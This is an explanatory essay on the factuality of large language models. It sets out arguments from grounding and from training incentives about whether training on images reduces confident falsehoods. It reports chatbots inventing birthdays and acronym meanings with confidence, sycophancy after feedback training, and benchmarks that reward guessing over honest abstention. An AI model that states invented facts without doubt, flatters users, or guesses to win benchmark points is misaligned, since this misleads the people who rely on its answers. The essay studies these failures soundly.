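# Factuality of large language models and whether multimodal training reduces confident falsehoods

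## What counts as a confident falsehood, and how models are trained on images

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots like ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer most ordinary factual questions correctly, but some of their answers are false, and a false answer usually reads like a true one. A confident falsehood is a false statement made with no sign of doubt when the model could have hedged or declined to answer. Developers now train most leading models on images as well as text, and often on video and sound. Researchers disagree about whether this makes confident falsehoods rarer.

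Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give a simple case in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They asked the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author, and told it to reply with a day and month only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

The first of these answers, 3 July, is false, so it is a failure of factuality, which is whether what a model says about the world is true. It is not a failure of faithfulness, which is whether an output agrees with a source the model was given, because the model was given no source. If the researchers had pasted in a biography that misprinted the birthday as 3 July, the same answer would have been faithful but still false. The answer is also overconfident, because the instructions allowed the model not to answer and it had no stable answer to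 give, yet it stated a date with no sign of uncertainty. To be a lie, the answer would have to differ from what the model believed and be intended to deceive. Three unrelated dates in a row are poor evidence that the model had the right date and concealed it.

Overconfidence is the hardest of these to define, because it can refer to the wording of an answer or to the probabilities behind it. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) uses the wording, and counts a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Applying this definition still takes some judgment. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots in November 2025 what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. GPT-5 first said that the letters can stand for different things,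 then gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Although this answer sounds careful, it is still a confident falsehood, because it expresses doubt only about which meaning the user has in mind and presents the invented meaning as real.

Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. A model with no information about someone's birthday could be perfectly calibrated by giving each day of the year a probability of about 0.3%. If the model then draws and prints one date, the reader sees only that date. A well-calibrated model can therefore still write confident falsehoods. To avoid them, it has to express its doubt in the text, either by hedging or by abstaining, which means declining to answer or saying that it does not know.

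### Hallucination and its rivals

Plausible output that is false or unsupported is usually called hallucination. Early research on text generation applied the word mostly to output that was unfaithful to its source. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) counted anything in a summary that the source article did not support as hallucinated. Trained annotators compared one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles with the articles themselves. An intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the source. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and would probably face Labour's Sadiq Khan, but one system's summary called Khan a "former London mayor". An extrinsic hallucination adds something that is not in the source. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, and a third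 put the election in 2016, which was correct but not stated in the article.

So a claim can be unsupported without being false, although most of the unsupported claims in these summaries were false. The annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of the summaries. Most of the hallucinations were extrinsic, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were false.

Later work kept the two terms but changed what a model's output is compared with. Kalai and colleagues (2025) call a hallucination intrinsic if it contradicts the user's prompt, as when DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", and extrinsic if it contradicts the training data or the outside world. The correct "2016" is a hallucination under the 2020 definition but not under this one. A count of hallucinations therefore means little unless the reader knows whether outputs were checked against the world or against a given source.

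Some authors object to the word "hallucination", which in psychiatry means a sensory experience with no outside stimulus. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, point out that language models have no sensory experiences. They prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for false details that a patient produces without recognizing them as false or meaning to deceive. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also uses "confabulation" in its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile* (2024), to mean "confidently stated but erroneous or false content". According to *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, patients and models fill gaps in similar ways, but the mechanisms are fundamentally different.

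Researchers also disagree about the newer term, "confabulation". *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it only for wrong answers that change arbitrarily with irrelevant details such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib may name the right protein variant on one run and the wrong one on the next. Kim and colleagues use the word only for nearly the opposite, an error that persists across every rephrasing, instruction and sampling setting they try. If any of these produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion", a category that would include the sotorasib error. The name refers to people who answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know it was Noah.

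Their audit also shows that researchers have used "hallucination" loosely. Of 91 papers from five major conferences with the word in the title, only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Among 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 said that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four said that their own work had done so. Many published figures may therefore count "I don't know" together with flat false answers. The labels that Kim and colleagues propose also have a gap, because they apply to questions rather than single answers. A flat false answer is left out of the count, even though it misleads the user, if the model says "I don't know" to some variant of the question and answers none of the variants correctly.

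### How a language model learns

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict each token (a word or a fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these predictions:

p(w₁w₂…wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁…wₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, to reduce the loss. Here the loss is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss on a token is 1.39 if p is 0.25 and 0.69 if p is 0.5. The loss measures how well the model predicts the text and has no separate term for truth, so pretraining favors true statements only to the extent that the text is true and its facts are regular or frequent enough to learn.

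A pretrained model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good replies, which is called instruction tuning. They then apply reinforcement learning from feedback. In the standard form, people compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and further training shifts the language model toward answers that the second model scores highly. Other versions replace the human judges with an AI system or, in fields like mathematics, with an automatic check of the result.

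Kalai and colleagues cite evidence that training on feedback in these later stages reduces some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science* warns that such training also makes models sycophantic, or too ready to agree with the user. It can also worsen calibration. In OpenAI's plots for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, probability matches accuracy closely after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning.

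### How images get in

Inside the model every token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers. A model that takes images needs vectors for those too.

Late fusion attaches an image encoder to a language model already trained on text. The encoder is a separate network, usually trained beforehand on pictures and captions. It divides an image into small squares called patches and turns them into vectors. A connector, often only one or two small layers, converts these into vectors that the language model can use. In the most common arrangement, the model processes them in the same sequence as the words of the user's question and predicts the answer token by token, as before. Developers train the combination on captioned images and then on questions and answers about images, which is called visual instruction tuning. If they keep the language model's own weights fixed, its answers to questions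 without an image cannot change. Updating the weights may help the model learn something from the pictures, or make it lose some of what it had learned from text.

Native multimodal pretraining trains a model from scratch on text and images together. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, describe late fusion as the dominant approach and object that its two halves learn separately, from different data and toward different goals. Their own models have no image encoder. A single layer turns each image patch into a vector, and the same network processes patches and words in one sequence.

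In both designs, developers usually compute the loss on text tokens only. Wu and colleagues exclude image positions from the loss, so their models are not trained to predict what a picture looks like. With this loss, an image can change the weights only by helping the model predict the accompanying text. A photograph of a bus can help it predict a caption that mentions the bus's color, but it is hard to see how any photograph would help it predict a stranger's date of birth. Some other native designs convert images into tokens and compute the loss on those too, which allows the model to generate images.

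Most systems handle video as a series of still images. They sample frames, perhaps one per second, convert each into vectors and place these in order, often with time markers. This takes a lot of computation. Wu and colleagues allow up to 1,536 tokens per image. At that rate, a minute of video at one frame per second would take about 92,000 tokens, but their models can handle only 4,096 at once. Developers therefore shrink the frames, merge neighboring patches or skip most of the footage. Wu and colleagues' experiments use only still images and text.

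### Two questions in one

Whether multimodal training reduces confident falsehoods is two questions: whether training on images changes a model's answers to text-only questions, and how reliable a model is when asked about an image.

An example from Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, shows why the answer to one does not settle the other. Suppose a user uploads a photograph of Tom Cruise, asks "What year was this actor born?" and gets the wrong year. The photograph may be too blurred. The model may fail to recognize the face, recognize it but fail to produce the date, or have no correct date to produce. Vo and colleagues separate the last two cases by asking again with the name in the question: "What year was Tom Cruise born?" If the model now answers correctly, it had the date but failed to retrieve it when it had to identify him from the photograph.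 The photograph stays in the prompt, so this is not quite a text-only question. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) examines this failure when the model can identify the subject of the picture. Its hypothesis is that identification uses so many of the network's layers that too few remain to retrieve the fact.

Therefore, neither the wrong year in the photograph case nor a right one would be evidence that image training changed how accurately the model answers typed questions.

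To test whether image training reduces confident falsehoods, an experimenter has to ask a model the same text-only questions before and after that training, or compare two models that differ only in whether they trained on images. Wu and colleagues take the second approach, holding the text at 250 billion tokens and varying the multimodal data from zero to 75 billion. Questions about images can't be used for this comparison because a text-only model cannot process images. The experimenter also has to count abstentions separately from wrong answers, because a model that guesses wrongly where it used to say "I don't know" produces more confident falsehoods with no change in accuracy.

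Four views of where confident falsehoods come from lead to different expectations about these tests. The grounding view is that text alone gives a model no contact with what words refer to, so images and video should help. The incentive view is that falsehoods come from rare facts that no model could learn reliably and from tests that give no credit for admitting ignorance, and images do little about either. The truth-indifference view, which borrows the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's concept of bullshit, is that models produce statements by a process that does not depend on whether the statements are true, even when some of the input is visual. Finally, some researchers argue that images introduce errors of their own, because a model can misread a picture or describe what usually appears in such pictures instead of what is there.

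## The case that text alone leaves models without contact with the world

The grounding view is older than large language models. Much of the AI of the 1980s rearranged symbols according to explicit rules that responded to the symbols' shapes and ignored what they stood for. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) asked how such symbols could have any meaning apart from what people read into them. Harnad compared the difficulty to learning Chinese from a Chinese-only dictionary, where looking up a word leads only to more Chinese words. Someone who already speaks another language might manage it, as cryptologists have with ancient scripts, by drawing on that language and on their experience of the world. But Harnad thought nobody could learn Chinese as a first language this way.

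Harnad proposed solving this problem by connecting words to perception. A system that sees horses can store copies of the shapes they cast on its sensors, which let it tell one horse from another. It can then learn which features separate horses from mules and donkeys, and attach the word "horse" to whatever has those features. Only some words need to be learned this way, so even a grounded system would learn a great deal through language. A speaker can explain "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and a listener who has learned "horse" and "stripes" from experience can then recognize a zebra at first sight.

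Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, applied the problem to language models. They define meaning as a set of pairs (e, i), where e is an expression and i is a communicative intent that a speaker can use e to convey. Intents usually concern things outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants opened. Text contains the expressions but not the intents, so they conclude that a system trained only on text "has a priori no way to learn meaning".

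Bender and Koller illustrate their argument with a thought experiment about an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and, although it knows no English, learns to predict how one of them replies to the other. Then it cuts the cable and sends the replies itself, which works well for small talk. When the remaining correspondent describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus can answer "Cool idea, great job!" because similar messages used to get that reply, but it could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects. When a bear attacks her and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, replied "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it the bear question.

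Newer models do much better. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) notes that language models now often give plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. A defender of the octopus argument can respond that these answers still mean nothing to the model. That may be right, but the argument is then about meaning and no longer about which questions the model gets wrong.

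Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who founded AMI Labs, makes a more practical argument. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026) that LeCun said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that the next breakthrough in AI would come from systems that understand and predict the physical world, not from large language models. He argued that any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice, but nobody has built a fully self-driving car. Predicting the next word works well for programming and mathematics, but most real-world events are much harder to predict than language. LeCun wants developers to build "world models", which learn physical laws and causes and predict the results of actions. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to work on world models and considers large language models a dead end.

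Video is an obvious material for such learning because it shows things people rarely describe in detail, such as what happens when someone knocks a glass off a table. But LeCun's examples are about skills, and a model that cannot drive may still answer questions about traffic rules correctly. His proposed remedy is also a different kind of system from a chatbot, so finding that a chatbot gained nothing from training on photographs would not refute his position.

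### From missing perception to false statements

Together these arguments suggest a case for multimodal training:

1. A model trained only on text encounters words but never the things they refer to.
2. It therefore learns how words relate to other words, but not how they relate to things.
3. Because of this gap, it makes more false statements than it otherwise would. (This is the step that needs evidence.)
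4. Images and video help to close the gap.
5. Training on images and video therefore makes false statements rarer.

Harnad, Bender and Koller argue for the first two steps. The third does not follow from them, because a text can be accurate whether or not its producer understands anything. Most sentences in a printed encyclopedia are true, even though the book has no understanding. Bender and Koller also warn against confusing what a speaker means to convey with what is true, since speakers can be mistaken or dishonest.

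In the later *Language writ large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT, Harnad writes that language models completely lack sensorimotor grounding, the capacity that lets people connect words to things and combine them into propositions that are true or false. Taken strictly, this would mean that a chatbot's sentences are neither true nor false until someone interprets them. A patient who reads the wrong dose and takes it is still harmed, so factuality should be judged by what readers understand a sentence to mean.

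The argument also does not explain why models give wrong answers without hedging. Missing perception explains, at most, why a model lacks a correct answer. A person who has never seen a zebra can say so, and a model with no information about an object's appearance could give the same kind of answer.

### What people leave unwritten

The best support for the third step is reporting bias, people's tendency to write about what is unusual and leave out what everyone can see. A writer who passes a field of white sheep will probably just call them sheep, but may well mention the color of a black one.

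Some invented numbers show how this could mislead a model. Suppose writers see 2,000 sheep, of which 1,900 are white and 100 are black. They mention the color of one in 100 white sheep and one in two black sheep, so their text describes 19 sheep as white and 50 as black. A model that learned these proportions perfectly would put the probability that a sheep is black, given that its color is mentioned, at about 72% (50/69), although 95% of the sheep are white. More text of the same kind would not help, because the proportions would stay the same. Photographs of all 2,000 sheep would correct the error.

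Real training text is more varied than this. Encyclopedias, farming manuals and children's books describe what sheep usually look like, and a model can learn to rely on such descriptions when asked about sheep in general. Text also contains a surprising amount of indirect information about how things look. In an experiment cited by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3, a model trained only on text, some color names with their RGB codes, the three numbers that set how much red, green and blue a screen displays. GPT-3 then did well at producing codes for color names it had not been shown. Another team recovered information about the coordinates of cities and countries from the internal representations of text-trained models, more accurately with larger models.

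Adding photographs does not automatically remove the bias either, because people write the captions. Someone who posts a picture of white sheep will probably caption it "sheep on a hillside". When the loss covers only text, a caption that leaves out the color teaches the model little about it. Visual instruction tuning can fill this gap with questions about the sheep's color. So can training the model to predict the image itself, or the next frames of a video.

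### Comparing models with and without images

*Symbols and grounding in large language models* suggests a way to study the dispute experimentally. If researchers can measure no difference between what grounded and ungrounded models learn about the same concepts, they have little basis for saying that grounding matters. One approach is to test both kinds of model on tasks with text-only input and output.

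The largest comparison that supporters can cite is *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). It used about 4,442 words that people had already rated in two surveys, one of 829 participants and one of 3,500. Of the 18 dimensions rated, seven were not tied to a particular sense or movement (such as how exciting a word is), six concerned the senses (such as how strongly people experience a flower by smelling it), and five concerned movements of parts of the body. Four models rated the words under the same instructions, four times each. GPT-3.5 and PaLM had been trained on text alone, and GPT-4 and Gemini on text and images.

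Xu and colleagues then tested whether a model's ratings differed from one person's more than two people's ratings differ from each other. On the seven general dimensions, the model was no further from people than people were from one another in 16 of 28 comparisons across the four models. The same was true in four of 24 comparisons for the senses and two of 20 for movement. Models with image training matched human ratings more closely on dimensions related to vision, including how easily a word calls up a mental picture. They also matched more closely on touch, which Xu and colleagues interpret as a possible transfer of knowledge from one sense to another.

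This is evidence that text-trained models represent sensory concepts in a less human-like way, but weaker evidence that training on images would fix this. All six of the close matches on the senses and movement came from GPT-4, while Gemini, which was also trained on images, had none. GPT-4 also differs from GPT-3.5 in more than its image training, so its advantage may have other causes. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, welcome the study as a way to separate the contributions of language and the senses, but a pair of models that differed only in whether they were trained on images would be much better for that purpose than four commercial products.

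The gap also varies between developers. In a second analysis, Xu and colleagues compared which words each model and each person treated as similar. OpenAI's two models matched people only slightly less well on the senses than on the general dimensions, by 0.13 standard deviations. The gap was much larger, at 1.87 standard deviations, for bodily movement, which a still photograph shows poorly. For Google's two models, both gaps were above two standard deviations.

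Fine-tuning on human ratings is another remedy, and it takes fewer resources than training on images. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (Wu, Conde, Reviriego and Brysbaert) reports that fine-tuning models on some of the human ratings substantially improved their own sensory and motor ratings. Earlier research cited by Xu and colleagues found that people born blind or with very limited vision can handle color concepts much as sighted people do. They have other senses, so they are not a perfect parallel to a text-only model, but they did not need to see colors to learn about them.

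None of these ratings is a factual claim. A model that underrates how much people experience a flower through smell misrepresents human experience, but it may still correctly identify which flowers are fragrant. The study supports a difference in what models learn, but that doesn't by itself establish a difference in how many falsehoods they state.

### When text is scarce

Images have a clearer effect when a model has little text to learn from. In *Visual Grounding Helps Learn Word Meanings in Low-Data Regimes*, Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas (2023) compared how well models learned word meanings from language alone and from language with images. Images helped models learn some aspects of word meaning more efficiently when training data was limited, but models trained on language alone matched or outperformed those that also saw images once they had a reasonably large amount of data.

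Even with little data, the benefit of training on images depended on the models having limited access to patterns in how words occur together. Zhuang, Fedorenko and Andreas conclude that current learning methods have difficulty combining these patterns with visual information. The models that did well with little data included a version of CLIP that learned to match images with single words instead of whole sentences. It may model how toddlers learn, since they often hear a word while looking at the thing it names.

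*Language with Vision* (2022) reports a similar benefit for an older technique, GloVe, which gives each word a vector based on the words that appear near it. The researchers trained GloVe on two small collections of text and adjusted the vectors using images. For both collections, the adjusted vectors more closely matched people's judgments of which words are similar in meaning.

These results weaken the grounding view as a general account of falsehoods, because leading language models train on enormous amounts of text. If a text-only model can learn what "sheep" means from millions of sentences, pictures of sheep may add little. But even a huge collection of text contains very little about some things. An obscure beetle may appear in hundreds of photographs but only two written descriptions, neither of which mentions the color of its legs. Images could help where text is this scarce. None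 of these studies tested that, since they measured word meanings and not factual answers.

### Reference without perception

Coelho Mollo and Millière dispute the second and fourth steps of the argument. They distinguish five things researchers call grounding: connecting a word's representation to the thing it refers to, to sensory representations, to other words, to a shared understanding between speakers, or to a store of knowledge. They argue that only the first, referential grounding, solves Harnad's problem. The others connect one representation to another. Inside a computer, a picture of a dog is also a list of numbers, so connecting it to the word "dog" does not explain how either comes to be about dogs.

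In their account, an internal state of a system refers to something if it meets two conditions. The state must carry information about that thing through a chain of causes, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because it carries that information. The second condition accounts for how representations can be wrong. Smoke cannot misrepresent a fire, but brain cells that evolved to detect edges make an error when they respond and there is no edge.

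Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that text-only models can meet both conditions. People who live in the world wrote the text, so it carries information about the world, just as books can inform readers about ancient cities they will never see. Fine-tuning a model for accuracy selects internal states that help it give true answers, and which answers are true depends on the world.

More tentatively, they argue that pretraining can be enough in some narrow domains. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model trained only to predict moves in written records of the board game Othello. Researchers found that it represented the state of the board internally. When they changed this representation so that one of the opponent's pieces counted as the model's own, its predictions changed to fit the altered board.

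On this account, images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. CLIP learns to match pictures with captions, and it is doubtful that this training selects for anything else. In late fusion with the language model's weights frozen, the combined system keeps whatever reference the language model already had, and the connector adds none. To show that richer data would not change the principle, Coelho Mollo and Millière imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do from birth. A model trained to predict these recordings would have far richer data than any chatbot, but it would still only be predicting data that humans had gathered.

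Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about systems that act. Discussing the paper on the Brains Blog, they point to recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which train on images, language and movements together. Training preserves some of a robot's internal states because they help it achieve a result in the physical world. This is close to what LeCun is asking for, and very different from adding captioned photographs to a chatbot's training data.

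Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but argues that the vector grounding problem remains unsolved. This dispute matters little for factuality, because the ability to refer would not by itself make a model's statements true. Coelho Mollo and Millière stress that a model that sometimes hallucinates can still refer. Their theory requires this, because only a representation that is about something can be wrong about it. For example, DeepSeek-V3's "3 July" is a false statement about Adam Kalai's birthday only if it is about his birthday.

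### The reply, and what it predicts

Supporters of the grounding view can give up the claim about reference and keep a simpler one about information, which needs no theory of meaning and can be tested by experiment. Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that their imaginary recordings would contain far more information about the structure of the world than text does, and that the difference is one of degree. A supporter can say that this difference is what matters, because text leaves out much of what people see, and a model trained on text will sometimes guess wrong about what is missing.

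If text alone leaves models without contact with the world, image training should help most with facts that people can see but seldom write down, such as the usual color of an object, which of two objects is larger, and where the handle is on a tool. Video should help with how things move, fall and break. The gains should be greater for things that appear in many pictures but little text than for things that writers have described at length.

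The gains should be small for dates, names and citations, because pictures seldom show them. An image that contains writing, such as a photograph of a gravestone, can show a date, but it gives the model the same information as a typed sentence would. Harnad's own theory also suggests this, because it holds that a system that has learned its basic words from experience still has to learn most other things from what people tell it.

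Controlled pretraining comparisons can test this prediction on text-only questions. If a model trained with images made fewer mistakes about the colors and sizes of objects but just as many about birthdays, the result would support the grounding view. If it improved equally on both, the more likely explanation would be something that came with the images, such as the additional text in their captions. If it did no better on colors and sizes, either the text had already supplied those facts or the training had failed to extract them from the images.

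## The case that training and scoring reward guessing

The incentive view is meant to explain errors that the grounding view does not, such as a model inventing a stranger's birthday. On this view, a model learns in pretraining to imitate text full of details it has no way to work out, so it produces similar details and gets many wrong. Later training could stop this, but most tests give a point for a lucky guess and nothing for "I don't know", so developers who want high scores have a reason to leave the guessing in.

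Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, proved the pretraining half of this argument as a theorem. One of their examples is a sentence reporting that someone called Alexa Wilkins ate a tuna sandwich at a certain restaurant last Tuesday. People post many sentences like this, so a program that predicts text well, such as a phone keyboard, should treat them as likely. But if the same program makes one up, it will almost certainly be false, because the lunches people might have eaten vastly outnumber the ones they did. Kalai and Vempala showed that this conflict between predicting well and writing truthfully remains even if every sentence in the training data is true, regardless of how the network is designed or whether it produces one word at a time.

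### Judging statements and producing them

In a 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech extended the theorem to cover questions and abstentions. They published a revised version in *Nature* in April 2026. Their proof connects writing with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A model that never wrote anything false would in effect have to reject every false statement it might have written. So if the training data is not enough to tell true statements of some kind from false ones, a model that fits the data well will write false ones.

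To make this precise, let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible but false ones, and assume that the training text contains only valid statements. The judge takes a test in which half the items come from the training distribution and the other half are random draws from E. Any language model can serve as the judge. It accepts a statement if its own probability of producing that statement is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of false statements, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is that, for any error-free training distribution and any language model,

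err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where:

- err is the probability that a statement produced by the model is false;
- err_iiv is the share of test items that the judge gets wrong ("iiv" stands for "is it valid");
- |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of false ones, which is small for things like dates, where one answer is right and hundreds are wrong;
- δ is the gap between two totals, the probability that the model gives to all the statements the judge accepts and the probability that the training distribution gives to the same statements.

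Suppose the statements are one person's 365 possible birthdays, and the model has no information about the date. It gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all. The judge is wrong about only the true half of the test, so err_iiv is one half. Since it accepts nothing, δ is zero. By the theorem, the error rate is at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.73%. The actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.73%.

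The factor of two appears in both kinds of error the judge can make. First, the judge may accept a false statement. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the judge accepts it only if the model produces it with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to the judge's. Second, the judge may reject true statements because the model gives each of them a probability of at most 1/|E|. These statements make up twice as large a share of the training text as of the test, since only half the test comes from that text. The model produces statements from below the threshold about as often as the training text does, to within δ. All but a small part of this output is false, because it includes at most |V| true statements, each with a probability of at most 1/|E|.

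The bound therefore matters only if δ is small, and pretraining tends to make it small. Suppose the accepted statements make up 60% of the training text but the model gives them a total probability of 50%. Raising all their probabilities by the same factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the loss. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is zero if a model can make such an adjustment and has reached a minimum of the loss, where the adjustment no longer helps. They call δ a weak form of miscalibration. It concerns how well the model's output matches the frequencies in its training text, not whether its answers express the right amount of confidence.

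### Facts that appear only once

A model can learn spelling from limited data because its patterns recur. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a million of them doesn't help a model predict another. For facts like these, Kalai and colleagues derive a bound from the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the total number of training examples.

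Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 statements about birthdays, in which 80 famous people appear ten times each and 200 obscure people appear once each. The singleton rate is 200/1,000, or 20%. If one statement is removed at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one giving that person's birthday. A new statement drawn from the same source should therefore also have about a 20% chance of concerning a person whose birthday is missing from the data. Alan Turing devised this way of estimating how much a sample has missed.

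For those people the model can do no better than guess. In their proof, Kalai and colleagues treat each missing birthday as if it were picked at random after training ended, which doesn't change the mathematics because nothing in the training data depends on that date. A guess then has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so the expected error rate over all the questions is 20% × 364/365, or about 19.9%.

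The full theorem allows for bad luck in the sample. With a probability of at least 99%,

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for birthdays), and N is the number of training examples. With 100 million examples and a singleton rate of 20%, the two corrections come to about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points. A model with δ = 0 must then get at least 18.0% of the questions wrong. The same theorem describes a simple model that memorizes every birthday it has seen and guesses the rest, and this model errs on at most 20.1%, so the lower bound is close to the best that anyone could prove. With only 1,000 examples, however, the last correction is larger than 1 and the bound gives no information.

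The predicted errors concern people who never appear in the training text. The 200 people who appear once are used to estimate how often a question will be about someone who never appears, and in the idealized setting a model can memorize their birthdays perfectly. The rate is also a share of statements, not of people. In the example, 200 of the 280 people (71%) appear once, but the famous people take up most of the text and, by assumption, most of the questions. A user who asks mainly about obscure people would see far more errors than the theorem's 20%.

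Adding "I don't know" to the training text does not solve the problem. A model that matches its training text abstains as often as the writers did, but the writers abstained when they themselves lacked the answer. The author of an obituary knows the date of birth and prints it, so a model trained on thousands of obituaries learns to supply a date whether or not it has the right one.

At the other extreme, capitals of countries appear many times in the training data, so their singleton rate is close to zero and models rarely get them wrong. Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known hallucinations, but they are harder to explain with this theory. Authors publicize their work, so most titles appear several times online, and Kalai and Vempala concluded that there is no statistical reason for models to invent them. Yet when Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for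 the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation, all three gave wrong titles.

They explain that a model can also err because it is a poor fit for the task, and that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The miscounted letters in "DEEPSEEK" are a clearer example of poor fit. DeepSeek-V3 receives the word in chunks such as "EEP", not letter by letter. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled the word out and found the single D. Other errors come from falsehoods in the training text, questions unlike anything in it, and problems that no computer could solve in a reasonable time.

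This is all plausible, but the theory is hard to refute with everyday examples, because errors on rare facts fit the bound and errors on common facts can be attributed to some other defect. A better test is whether error rates rise and fall with the singleton rate when researchers control the training data. Miao and Kearns tested this relationship experimentally, and Kalai and colleagues report that the results largely support it.

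### What the theorems leave open

Kalai and Vempala warn against reading the title *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* as proof that hallucination will never go away. The theorems apply to models that match their training text, and a developer can build one that does not. In the earlier example of the person with the unknown birthday, a model that always replies "I don't know" never makes an error, because that reply counts as valid. If the training text always gives the date, δ is 1, its largest possible value, and the bound no longer rules out an error rate of zero.

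Kalai and colleagues describe a less extreme system, made from a calculator and a database of questions and answers, which responds "I don't know" to anything else. It could give the chemical symbol for gold and would never hallucinate. In a summary for general readers, they argue that hallucinations are not inevitable, but that better accuracy will not eliminate them. Some questions have no available answer, so no model will answer everything correctly, but a model can decline to answer.

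A system can also search the web, which makes many rare facts easy to get right, since a single obituary is enough if the model can find it. But Kalai and colleagues point out that search sometimes finds nothing, and the model must then still choose between guessing and abstaining. Search also helps little with errors like miscounted letters.

A model can have a high δ without being overconfident. To abstain in the right places, it must depart from the patterns of its training text but still estimate well which answers it is likely to get right. The theorems do not establish whether models estimate this well.

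The main published criticism concerns the assumptions of the original theorem. *Innovation* (2026) points out that one version of Kalai and Vempala's bound contains an error term that grows with the size of the training corpus, so the bound is vacuous for a large enough corpus. Kalai and Vempala avoid this by also assuming that all the statements missing from the training data are equally likely, on average, to turn up later. The objection is correct but not entirely new, because they say that the version without this assumption is meaningful only when falsehoods outnumber facts by much more than the number of training documents. *Innovation* is closer to a refinement than a refutation, since it also derives its own lower bounds and presents them as a complement to theirs.

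Even with the extra assumption, the original theorem is weak for birthdays. At 99% confidence, its simplest form subtracts from the bound 300 times the ratio of facts to possible falsehoods. This ratio is tiny for lunches or citations, but it is 1/364 for birthdays, so the theorem subtracts about 0.82. The bound is therefore uninformative unless more than 82% of the statements are one-offs. The later theorem subtracts only 2/364, so the birthday example depends on it.

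That theorem also makes the strong assumption that correct answers are random and unrelated to one another. Few real facts are that arbitrary. A person's first name is a clue to the decade of their birth, and a dissertation's title is a clue to its author's later research. Where such clues exist, a model can guess better than the theorem assumes, so the share of facts that appear only once in training overstates the errors it has to make.

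### Why a guess beats an honest blank

To explain why confident falsehoods survive the later stages of training, Kalai and colleagues compare models to students taking an exam. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer or a blank earns zero, the expected score of a guess equals its probability of being right. Even a random date, with a 1 in 365 chance of being right, therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know".

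Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten influential tests of language models grade every answer as right or wrong and give no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies from 1 to 10. Its instructions suggest 3 or 4 for a reply that does not help the user and 5 or 6 for a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" may score lower than an invented answer.

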